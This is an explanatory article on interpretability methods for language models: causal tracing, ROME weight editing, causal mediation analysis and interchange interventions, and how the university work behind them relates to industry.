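# Causal tracing and ROME-style model editing: university methods and what industry made of them

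## Background on transformers, facts and the research groups

Causal tracing and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) are methods for studying how a language model produces statements of fact. Causal tracing finds the internal states that a factual prediction depends on. ROME changes a single weight matrix so that the model gives a different answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), working mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. They came out of universities, but companies now build the most capable models, which raises the question of how much of the university work those companies took up.

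### From a prompt to the next word

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected continuation is "Seattle". Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. The conference slides of Meng and colleagues show seven tokens for this prompt: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The fragment "le" will be important later because it is the last token of the subject.

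Each token then gets a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The model looks up the token's row in a table, the embedding matrix, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. In Llama-2-7B, a smallish open model from Meta, such a vector has 4,096 entries. From here on the model keeps one running vector per token and updates it layer by layer. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state; many authors call the running vector the residual stream. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, the update is

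$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m$ the output of its MLP module (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer).

Attention moves information between tokens, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token's state and a key vector from the state of each token up to and including the current one. Each token's score is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by the square root of the head's width. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies a transformed copy of each token's state by its weight and adds the results. A layer runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

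The MLP module works on one token at a time:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(u)\big), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

Here $u$ is the sum of the token's running vector and the layer's attention output. $\gamma$ rescales $u$, $W_{fc}$ expands it into a longer vector, and $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, giving $k$. $W_{proj}$, the matrix that ROME edits, then brings $k$ back to the original length.

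After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state of the last token, here "downtown", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That yields one score $z_w$ for every entry $w$ in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{Seattle}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Seattle}}}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Attention only runs backwards, so the state at "The" in the example is the same whatever comes after it, and "le" is the first position whose state can reflect the whole name. The model makes its prediction from the position of "downtown", a word that doesn't indicate any particular city. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so it must carry something about the Space Needle from the earlier tokens to the last one. The equations don't determine at which layer this happens, or whether the information carried is the name or already the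 city.

Every layer only adds to the running vector, so the last hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs at that position. Ferrando and colleagues show how to split the final scores into one direct contribution per component. But an MLP module that acts on "le" adds to the vector of "le", not to that of "downtown", where the model predicts "Seattle". Its direct contribution to the score of "Seattle" is therefore exactly zero, even if the prediction would fail without it. To find its influence, researchers have to change its output and let the rest of the model run.

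Real models differ from this textbook picture. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues also tested ROME, computes attention and MLP in parallel. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further variants. Llama 3 has a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts, in which a layer holds many small MLPs and each token passes through only some of them. A model with such a mixture has no one obvious matrix per layer to edit, so a result on GPT-2 XL may not carry over to a recent company model.

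### What counts as a fact

Meng and colleagues write a factual association as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. Their running example is (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). To test for an association, they give the model a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, and check whether it continues with the object. The association need not be true. If an edit makes the model answer "Paris", then (Space Needle, is located in, Paris) is a factual association of the edited model.

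A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, since the model may just be repeating a familiar string. On their project page, Meng and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. Generalization means that the model's answer stays consistent across different wordings. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also recommend a trip to France to someone who wants to see it. Specificity means that changing one fact doesn't change others, so the same model should still place the Seattle Art Museum in Seattle.

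This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "fact". Associations have a direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits, although a person would regard them as one piece of knowledge. They also did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, so claims based on their work about "where models store knowledge" apply only to triples of this kind.

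### Why reading a state is not enough

Probing is the older way to study hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states for many inputs, labels each with some property, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the state. In the Seattle example, one could take the state at the last token of each of several thousand landmark names and train a probe to predict the city. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the states contain information about the city, but the model may not use that information when it writes "Seattle". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses this limitation, which arises because the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is trained, and the measurement doesn't use the model's own predictions.

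Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover information that doesn't help a network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors; when the networks started from random vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%. These were small networks with pre-transformer designs, but transformers have the same problem because their running vector also carries information from the embeddings.

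Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested what happens to a model's predictions when information is removed from it. They used BERT, a Google transformer that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. A probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's word accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. For coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the probe reached 92.3%, and deletion cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. BERT's predictions therefore depended much more on part of speech than on whether a word begins a phrase, although probes could read both properties almost equally well.

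Elazar and colleagues deleted information from the last layer, but BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. To test grammatical dependencies, they removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Removing random directions did almost as much damage as the targeted deletion (word accuracy was 12.3% after random deletion and 7.1% after targeted deletion), so that result is weak evidence about dependencies. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), compared the deletion procedure with two more precise ones and found that in two of three cases random deletions hurt the model more than the original procedure did. The contrast between phrase boundaries and part of speech seems too large for the procedure's imprecision to explain, but the exact sizes are unreliable.

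*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) provides the most direct demonstration. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked for the direction that encodes birth year in the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of the name. They then replaced one person's component along that direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the second person's. Of the three directions they compared, the one from an ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest decoding error, but steering with it gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. The direction from a regularized probe decoded less accurately but reduced the steering error to 7.1. A direction fitted to the outcome of interventions had the highest decoding error and the lowest steering error, 6.4.

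The reason is a bit of algebra. Along any one principal direction of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of that direction with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of prompts and $\lambda$ the strength of the regularization. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda = 0$. A direction along which the states barely vary then has a tiny denominator, and even an accidental covariance earns it a huge weight. The probe ends up pointing mostly along directions that do nothing in the model. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, so overfitting flatters the plain probe's decoding. That does not rescue it as a guide to what the model uses. It is also worth noticing that an error of 6.4 is still about two and a half decades per person (the square root, in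 units of ten years), so even the best single direction captures only part of how the model arrives at a birth year.

Some probes do pick out features that matter, but it takes an intervention to show this. In a 2018 study included in Belinkov's review, researchers nudged hidden states along a probe's gradient and improved a model's grammar on test sentences. For the Space Needle, an intervention means running the model, replacing the hidden state at "le" in some layer with another vector, and measuring how the probability of "Seattle" changes. If it changes, the state matters for this prediction. Even then, the same concept may have undiscovered representations elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution about directions that steer a model.

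### Who developed the interventions

In 2020 Jesse Vig, Stuart Shieber and colleagues, in a collaboration centred on Harvard, applied causal mediation analysis to language models, measuring how much of an input's influence passes through a chosen component. At Stanford, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions in 2020 and 2021. These test whether a network follows a stated algorithm by copying a state from its run on one real input into its run on another. In 2022 Meng, Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel, published causal tracing and ROME. Belinkov, who wrote the review of probing, also co-wrote the 2020 mediation paper.

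### Adopted, scaled or superseded

A company laboratory is a research group inside a firm that builds or sells AI models, not a university or non-profit. It might adopt, scale or supersede a university method, and showing each of these requires different evidence.

Adoption means that the laboratory used the method in recognisable form. Good evidence would be a paper, a code release or a system card (the technical document that a company publishes with a model) in which the company's staff replace hidden states and report the change in output, or compute an edit and write it into the weights. An experiment on GPT-2 by company researchers is research use, and is little evidence about the company's products. A citation alone doesn't count. For example, Barez and colleagues cite the ROME paper for the statement that MLPs often retrieve facts, which they could write without running a trace. Emneby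 and colleagues used a search procedure devised by Geiger and colleagues to fit a direction, and reported how well that direction steered the model. This would count as adoption here if they worked at a company instead of Berkeley. Hiring a former author doesn't count by itself, nor does a resemblance between two methods, since changing activations is a fairly obvious thing to try for anyone who has access to them.

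Scaling a method means reducing the compute it needs or applying it to larger models while still computing the same thing. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so restoring every hidden state of the seven-token Space Needle prompt one at a time takes 336 runs of the model for one fact. Convincing evidence of scaling would include the size of the model, the number of runs saved, and a comparison of the faster version with the exact one on a sample. Using a different method on a bigger model is not scaling. MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts, came from the same university researchers, so it is evidence that the method can be extended but not that any company extended it.

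Superseding is the hardest to establish, because it requires that the laboratory had the same job to do and chose another tool for it. The best evidence is a direct comparison or, failing that, a stated reason for the choice. A later publication date does not prove it. The answer also depends on how one describes the job. A system that looks up a document before it answers can report that a landmark has moved, even though its model would still name the old city without the document. Document lookup may well have superseded weight editing if the job is to give users correct answers, but not if the job is to change what the model itself predicts. Companies publish selectively, so a laboratory's silence about ROME is not evidence that it replaced the method. The laboratory may have rejected ROME, may use it internally, or may never have tried it.

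## Measuring what a component carries

Replacing the hidden state at "le" and checking how the probability of "Seattle" changes can show only that the state matters. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the name's influence passes through that state, and interchange interventions test what the state represents.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where researchers use it to study treatments such as drugs. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined its quantities in the form used here. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied them to language models.

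Pearl's example is a drug with a side effect. The drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is the mediator, the thing through which part of the drug's influence passes. Let $x$ be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not, $z(x)$ the aspirin the patient then takes, and $y(x, z)$ the outcome. The three effects are

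$$\text{total} = y(1, z(1)) - y(0, z(0))$$

$$\text{natural direct} = y(1, z(0)) - y(0, z(0))$$

$$\text{natural indirect} = y(0, z(1)) - y(0, z(0))$$

The direct effect describes a patient who gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without it. The indirect effect describes a patient who doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. "Natural" means that each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have chosen, rather than an amount fixed for everybody.

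Doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so they estimate these quantities from groups of people, which requires assumptions. As Vig and colleagues point out, this problem doesn't arise with language models. A researcher can run the same prompt repeatedly, set any internal component to any value, and measure the result.

The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose the outcome is the product $xz$, and the treatment raises both $x$ and $z$ from 1 to 2. The total effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the direct and indirect effects are each 2 − 1 = 1. The remaining 1 appears only when both variables change. The size of an effect also depends on the starting point. Raising only $z$ from 1 to 2 when both variables start at 1 adds 1 to the outcome, but lowering only $z$ from 2 to 1 when both start at 2 subtracts 2. This matters for causal tracing,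 which starts from a damaged input.

### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", so the odds of "he" against "she" are 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the odds rise to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the odds:

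$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(Without rounding the odds first, it would be about 93.8.)

To find a component's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the component to the value it has when the prompt says "man". To find the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but keep the component at its "nurse" value. Copying an internal state from one run into another is now generally called activation patching.

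They tested two kinds of mediator. The first was single neurons, meaning single entries of the hidden state at the profession word. For these, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman", and used only professions that GPT-2 reads as one token.

The second kind was attention heads, for which they used sentences from two existing collections, Winobias (160 and 130 examples from its two parts) and Winogender (44). A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", continued with either "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. To test a head, they changed "she" to "he" and copied over the head's attention weights at the pronoun.

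The bias comes from training, since the average total effect on the profession prompts was 112.28 for the small GPT-2 and 0.12 for a copy with random weights. GPT-2 XL had the largest effect, 225.22, but the smaller trained models showed no steady increase with size. On Winobias the effect mostly grew with size, from 0.12 in the smallest model to 1.05 in GPT-2 XL.

The effect was concentrated in a few heads. The small GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and on Winobias changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The selection procedure picked its first six heads from layers 4 and 5. Some of the other 134 heads also matter. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so the ten match a total in which some contributions have already cancelled. The heads seem to act fairly independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of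 the effect of changing them all together.

For neurons, by contrast, the effects were strongest in the embeddings and the first layer, with a small rise in the middle layers. The embedding result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as typing "man". The indirect effect of the full embedding must therefore equal the total effect. The more interesting finding is that changing a tiny fraction of the neurons reproduced the effect of changing all of them.

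Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. They call this surprising for such a nonlinear model, and the product example shows why nobody could have assumed it.

### Testing a component against an algorithm

An effect size measures how much a component matters, but not what it carries. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a tiny network that adds four numbers. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, one component holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Each contributes 7 to the answer, 14, so integrated gradients, which scores components by their contribution to the output, gives both the same score although they do different things. The paper makes this point about integrated gradients, but it also applies to an average indirect effect, because that too is a single number per component.

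Their alternative has three stages, which they explain with a network that adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$.

1. State an algorithm. Perhaps the network first computes $S_1 = x + y$ and then adds $z$.
2. Choose an alignment, which pairs each variable of the algorithm with a place in the network. Here $S_1$ might correspond to the state at some location $L_1$.
3. Swap. Run the network on one input, replace the state at $L_1$ with the state from a second input, and compare the output with what the algorithm predicts for the same swap.

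Take (1, 2, 3) as the first input and (4, 5, 6) as the second. The algorithm's answer for the first input is 6. If $S_1$ takes its value from the second input, 4 + 5 = 9, the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network should therefore also output 12 after the swap at $L_1$. In general, for inputs $a$ and $a'$, the test is

$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where $C$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, and the arrow means "takes its value from the run on".

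If the network still outputs 6, it doesn't use $L_1$ for this sum. If it outputs 15, the state at $L_1$ carries all three numbers, because 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. Only 12 agrees with the hypothesis. Mediation analysis would report an effect for both 12 and 15, with a larger effect for 15.

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the match holds for every pair of inputs, and for the algorithm's other variables too. Digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs for $S_1$ alone. The formal definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires agreement for every input and every intervention on the network's aligned parts.

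The test rules out a kind of false positive that probes can produce. Geiger and colleagues built a small network with a component that holds exactly $x + y$ but has an output weight of zero. A probe would read the sum from this component perfectly, but swapping its state would leave the output at 6.

However, passing the test doesn't prove that the network has added $x$ and $y$ by $L_1$. Suppose $L_1$ held copies of $x$ and $y$, and a later layer added them. The swap would bring in 4 and 5, the later layer would add them to 3, and the output would still be 12. So passing the test shows only that $L_1$ carries the information about $x$ and $y$ that later layers need, and no information about $z$ that affects the output.

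### Seven million swaps in BERT

Interchange interventions were first used on language. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied how BERT determines whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with one word more general than the other. For example, holding flowers implies holding plants. Adding "not" reverses the implication, so "The three children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers.

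A short algorithm solves every pair. It finds the relation between the two words, stores it in a variable called *lexrel*, and returns that relation, reversed if the sentences contain "not". A BERT model trained on an ordinary dataset for this task was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was nearly always ignoring the negation. After further training on negated examples, it was right on 90.0% of negated pairs whose substituted words were not in those examples. This left open whether it had learned something like the algorithm.

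Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might store *lexrel*: the 12 layers at each of the two substituted words and at a special token at the start of its input. They tried random swaps at all 36 and chose the most promising place, layer 3 at the substituted word in the second sentence. They then ran the swap there for every ordered pair of examples, about 7 million in all. BERT's answer should stay the same after a swap if the two examples had the same word relation, and flip if they didn't.

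BERT did not match the algorithm over the whole dataset. The researchers therefore searched for subsets in which every swap between two members gave the predicted answer, and found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest is less than 4% of the data, but it is very unlikely to be an accident, because all 9,506 ordered swaps between different members had to match the prediction. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$.

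This is good evidence that BERT does something like the algorithm on some inputs, but little evidence about the rest. The 98 examples involve only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, so they aren't a random sample. Larger subsets may exist, though, because a simple greedy search found these at only one of the 36 places. Probes would have suggested a much stronger conclusion, since they could decode *lexrel* at 34 of the 36 places.

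The 2021 paper applied the method to a harder dataset, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT had a test accuracy of 88.5%, and an LSTM, an older type of network, had 46.3%. The researchers compared both networks with a tree-shaped algorithm that works out how each pair of matching phrases is related and combines the results. They tested each of the algorithm's variables at each location, using all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. For almost every variable, BERT matched the algorithm at some location on a sizeable subset of the examples. The LSTM's subsets were much smaller. For the relation between the two object phrases, the best location was layer 4, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

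The sizes of these subsets need some care because Geiger and colleagues required only that a subset contain at least one swap that should change the algorithm's answer. When two examples have the same value for a variable, swapping it doesn't change the algorithm's answer, and swapping a location that plays no part in the computation doesn't change the model's answer either. A large subset could therefore consist mostly of such agreements. The method is also slow. The 154 combinations of variable and layer took 1.15 hours each on average, about 177 hours in total, for a model that is small by current standards.

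### What causal tracing owes to each

Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's embeddings, then restores one clean hidden state at a time to see whether the model outputs the correct answer again. All three methods copy a state from one run into another, but differ in which runs they use and what they measure.

| Method | Run that receives the state | Run that supplies it | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
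| Mediation analysis of gender bias | "The nurse said that" | "The man said that" | Proportional change in the odds of "he" against "she" |
| Interchange intervention | First input | Second input | Whether the output equals the algorithm's prediction |
| Causal tracing | Prompt with a noisy subject | The same prompt without noise | Rise in the probability of the correct object |

Causal tracing computes the same thing as the indirect effect of Vig and colleagues, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. If $P_*$ is the probability of the correct object $o$ in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is

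$$\text{IE} = P_*\big(o \mid h_i^{(l)} \text{ restored}\big) - P_*(o)$$

This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt corresponding to the patient without the drug and the restored state to the aspirin.

One difference is that causal tracing subtracts probabilities, whereas the main results on gender bias are proportional changes in odds. In the nurse example, "he" trails "she" by 19.3 percentage points before the change and leads by 29.1 after it, a shift of 48.4 points. If "he" had started at 0.31% instead of 3.1%, the shift would be only slightly larger, at 51.2 points, but the proportional effect would grow tenfold, to about 947. Ratios give a lot of weight to prompts on which one answer starts out very unlikely, while probability differences can hide changes among unlikely answers. But Vig and colleagues also tried plain differences, which they noted are closer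 to Pearl's original definition, and found that their results held.

The choice of baseline matters more because it changes what the test measures. Suppose two hidden states each carry enough about the Space Needle to produce "Seattle". Replacing one in an intact run has no effect, because the other still produces the answer, while restoring one in a corrupted run fully recovers it. If the model needs both states, replacing either one in an intact run removes the answer, but restoring either one alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover it. A high causal tracing score therefore means a state is enough to recover the answer, given whatever survived the corruption, but not that the model would fail without that state.

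In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an earlier version of the ROME paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) cite Pearl and Vig for the idea of an indirect effect. They also credit Vig's group with introducing causal mediation as a way to find neurons that contribute to gender bias.

They describe their addition as "paired interventions", a corruption and a restoration, which can measure positive effects as well as negative ones. This distinguishes their method from the erasure experiments of Elazar and colleagues, which can only remove information. It distinguishes the method less clearly from the gender-bias experiments, where copying a state from the "man" run into the "nurse" run also adds information. The practical changes are more substantial. Using noise removes the need to find a second prompt that differs in the right way, and causal tracing restores whole hidden states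 at every token and layer, whereas the neuron experiments looked only at the profession word.

Neither the final ROME paper nor the earlier version cites the Stanford work or any other paper by Geiger. The earlier version's reference list is incomplete (it omits Pearl, whom the text cites), but that version's discussion of related causal methods doesn't mention Geiger's work either.

The opening figure of the earlier version shows something very close to an interchange intervention. Meng and colleagues copy hidden states from a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, using real inputs with no added noise. At some positions, copying a single state changes O'Neal's predicted sport from basketball to soccer.

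This resemblance doesn't show that the experiment was borrowed from Geiger's work, because it also follows directly from Vig's, with O'Neal in place of "nurse" and Rapinoe in place of "man". It also lacks the distinctive part of Geiger's method, a stated algorithm whose predictions the swaps have to match. The only citations are in the Stanford papers, which cite Vig. Geiger's 2020 paper cites both Vig and Pearl's 2001 paper, and the 2021 paper lists Vig's method among the very few general ones based on changing internal states. On this evidence, interchange interventions came first and causal tracing developed in parallel, with both drawing on Pearl's work. A private conversation or uncited reading could still have influenced causal tracing, but the papers contain no evidence of either.

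### A common framework and its weak point

A later theory paper by Geiger and others, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), defines interchange interventions generally enough to cover the other two methods. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input while fixing chosen components at the values they take on other inputs. The natural indirect effect is measured with "nurse" in the prompt and the component's value from "man", and the natural direct effect is measured with the two words swapped. Mediation analysis measures how much the output changes, while causal abstraction checks whether the new output matches the one predicted by a higher-level causal model.

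The paper also allows chained interchange interventions, in which a component takes the value it would have after an earlier swap. Researchers can then trace influence along a particular route, such as from "le" through one MLP module to the last token, rather than only through a single point.

Causal tracing fits less well because it adds noise to the embeddings. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats interchange interventions as a special case of ordinary interventions, restricted to values that arise when the model runs on some input. The clean states that causal tracing restores meet this condition, but the noisy embeddings don't, since no prompt would produce them. An algorithm that looks up cities for landmarks has no output for "Space Needle plus noise", so a noisy run can measure an effect but can't test whether the model implements the algorithm. Swapping one real subject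 for another, such as O'Neal for Rapinoe, would allow that test.

The 2023 work also removed a restriction of the earlier experiments, which always swapped a whole hidden state. A variable may occupy only part of a state, or be spread over many of its entries. Distributed interchange interventions can swap just the part that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, the first input's state $h$ becomes

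$$h' = h + v\,v^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

where $h_{\text{source}}$ is the state from the second input. The birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B used this kind of swap.

The main weakness of the framework is that more freedom in choosing the alignment makes the test easier to pass. In the addition problem, an ordinary swap at a location that carries all three numbers gives 15 instead of 12, so the hypothesis that the location stores $x + y$ fails. But suppose the researcher may use any function to read a variable from a state and write a new value into it. They could then define writing "$x + y = 9$" into the state for (1, 2, 3) as replacing it with the state for (4, 5, 3). The network would output 12 and pass. As long as the network can add, this would work at any layer that preserves the three numbers, even one before any addition has taken place. The researcher would then be crediting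 the network with a sum that the alignment computed.

Copying fixed vectors rules out this trick, and restricting the swap to linear directions limits it, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks store variables in such simple forms. A claim that a model implements an algorithm therefore means little unless the researchers list the alignments they allowed and report how many they tried.

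## Tracing where a fact is recalled

Causal tracing measures the indirect effect of every hidden state in a prompt, one at a time. It produces a grid with one number for each token at each layer.

### The procedure

For "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle" as the correct object $o$, Meng and colleagues use three kinds of run.

1. The clean run. Run the model on the prompt, store the hidden state at every token and layer, and record the probability of "Seattle", $P(o)$.
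2. The corrupted run. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (Space, Need, le) before the first layer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Record the new probability, $P_*(o)$.
3. The restored run. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the hidden state at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ with its stored clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual and record the probability again.

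The total effect (TE) is the damage that the noise does:

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect is the rise from $P_*(o)$ to the probability in the restored run. It measures how much of this damage is repaired by restoring one clean state. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues repeat the process with ten noise samples per prompt. The Space Needle prompt has 336 hidden states, so it requires 3,360 restored runs.

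Meng et al. traced only facts that GPT-2 XL knew. They had the model continue prompts from CounterFact, their own dataset of factual statements, and kept the cases in which it named the right object before any other capitalized word. They then averaged the effects over a sample of 1,000 of these cases.

### The early site and the late site

The table gives the averages for GPT-2 XL, with layers numbered from 0 to 47.

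| What is clean | Probability of the correct word | Rise over the corrupted run, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (clean run) | 27.0% | 18.5 |
| Everything except the subject (corrupted run) | 8.47% | 0 |
| One hidden state at the last subject token, layer 15 | 15.0% | 6.5 (main text: 8.7) |
| Ten MLP outputs at the last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.5 (main text: 6.6) |
| Ten attention outputs at the last subject token | about 10% | 1.6 |
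| Ten attention outputs at the last prompt token, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 |

The grid has two regions with large effects. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. It is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position, and restoring the final-layer state there must recover the clean answer completely. The early site, which was the new finding, is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring a single clean vector at "le" recovers a good part of the answer even though the inputs at "Space" and "Need" still contain noise.

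The size of that part is unclear because the paper gives two figures. The main text puts the average indirect effect at layer 15 at 8.7 points, which is 47% of the total effect. Appendix B.1 puts the restored probability at 15.0%, and subtracting 8.47% leaves 6.5 points, or 35%. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the ten MLP outputs, which agrees with the main text, so the hidden-state figure may be a mistaken repeat of that number. If so, the restored probability for the hidden state would be about 17.2%. Until this is resolved, it is safer to cite both figures.

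The effects can be much larger for individual facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best ten consecutive MLP outputs separately for each fact, the probability averaged 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. This figure is optimistic, because picking the best of many positions favours those that score well by chance. But it also shows that the averages are low partly because the best position differs from fact to fact.

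The same two sites appeared in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In both models, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than it did in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that shallower models have to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two.

### Freezing the MLP modules

Restoring MLP outputs can bring back part of the answer, but a clean hidden state at "le" might not work through the MLPs, since attention could carry it directly to the last token. To test this, Meng and colleagues again restored a hidden state at the last subject token, but this time kept the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Any remaining effect had to travel by routes that avoid those MLPs.

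States in the lowest layers lost their effect under this test, while states in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. These results suggest that a low-layer state holds the name, which the middle MLP modules still have to turn into something the model can use to predict "Seattle". Once they have done so, their further activity matters little.

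This test is the main support for the hypothesis Meng and colleagues draw from tracing. They propose that the middle MLP modules take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's stored properties to the running vector, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They also conjecture that any middle layer could store any given fact. Whether successful edits confirm the hypothesis is a separate question.

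The frozen outputs come from a noisy subject, so freezing removes the right information and also adds some wrong information. This interference could cause part of the loss in the lowest layers, which weakens the inference somewhat.

### Names that break the pattern

The last subject token isn't always the one that matters. When the model is asked who makes "Windows Media Player", restoring states at "Windows", but not at the end of the name, brings back "Microsoft". GPT-2 XL uses "Mitsubishi" to predict where "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters, and mainly "Madame" to predict where Madame de Montesson died. In a trace about a pianist, no part of the name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt.

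Most of these exceptions make sense. "Windows" already identifies the company, while "le" means nothing without "Space" and "Need" before it. The Madame de Montesson example is more worrying, because a title can't identify a person. The model probably guessed a French city from a French form of address, and the filter keeps correct guesses as well as remembered facts. The averages over 1,000 prompts therefore mix recall and guessing in unknown proportions.

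### Noise or another subject

Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the amount and type of noise. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for them to measure repairs. Uniform noise, and normal noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave smaller but usable effects. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the early site did not move, so the last subject token does not stand out only because it is the last corrupted one.

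But all of these variants still feed the model vectors that no text produces. The alternative is to swap in another real subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapped subjects on 145 pairs of factual prompts in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, work Zhang did as an intern at Google. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five adjacent MLP outputs at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

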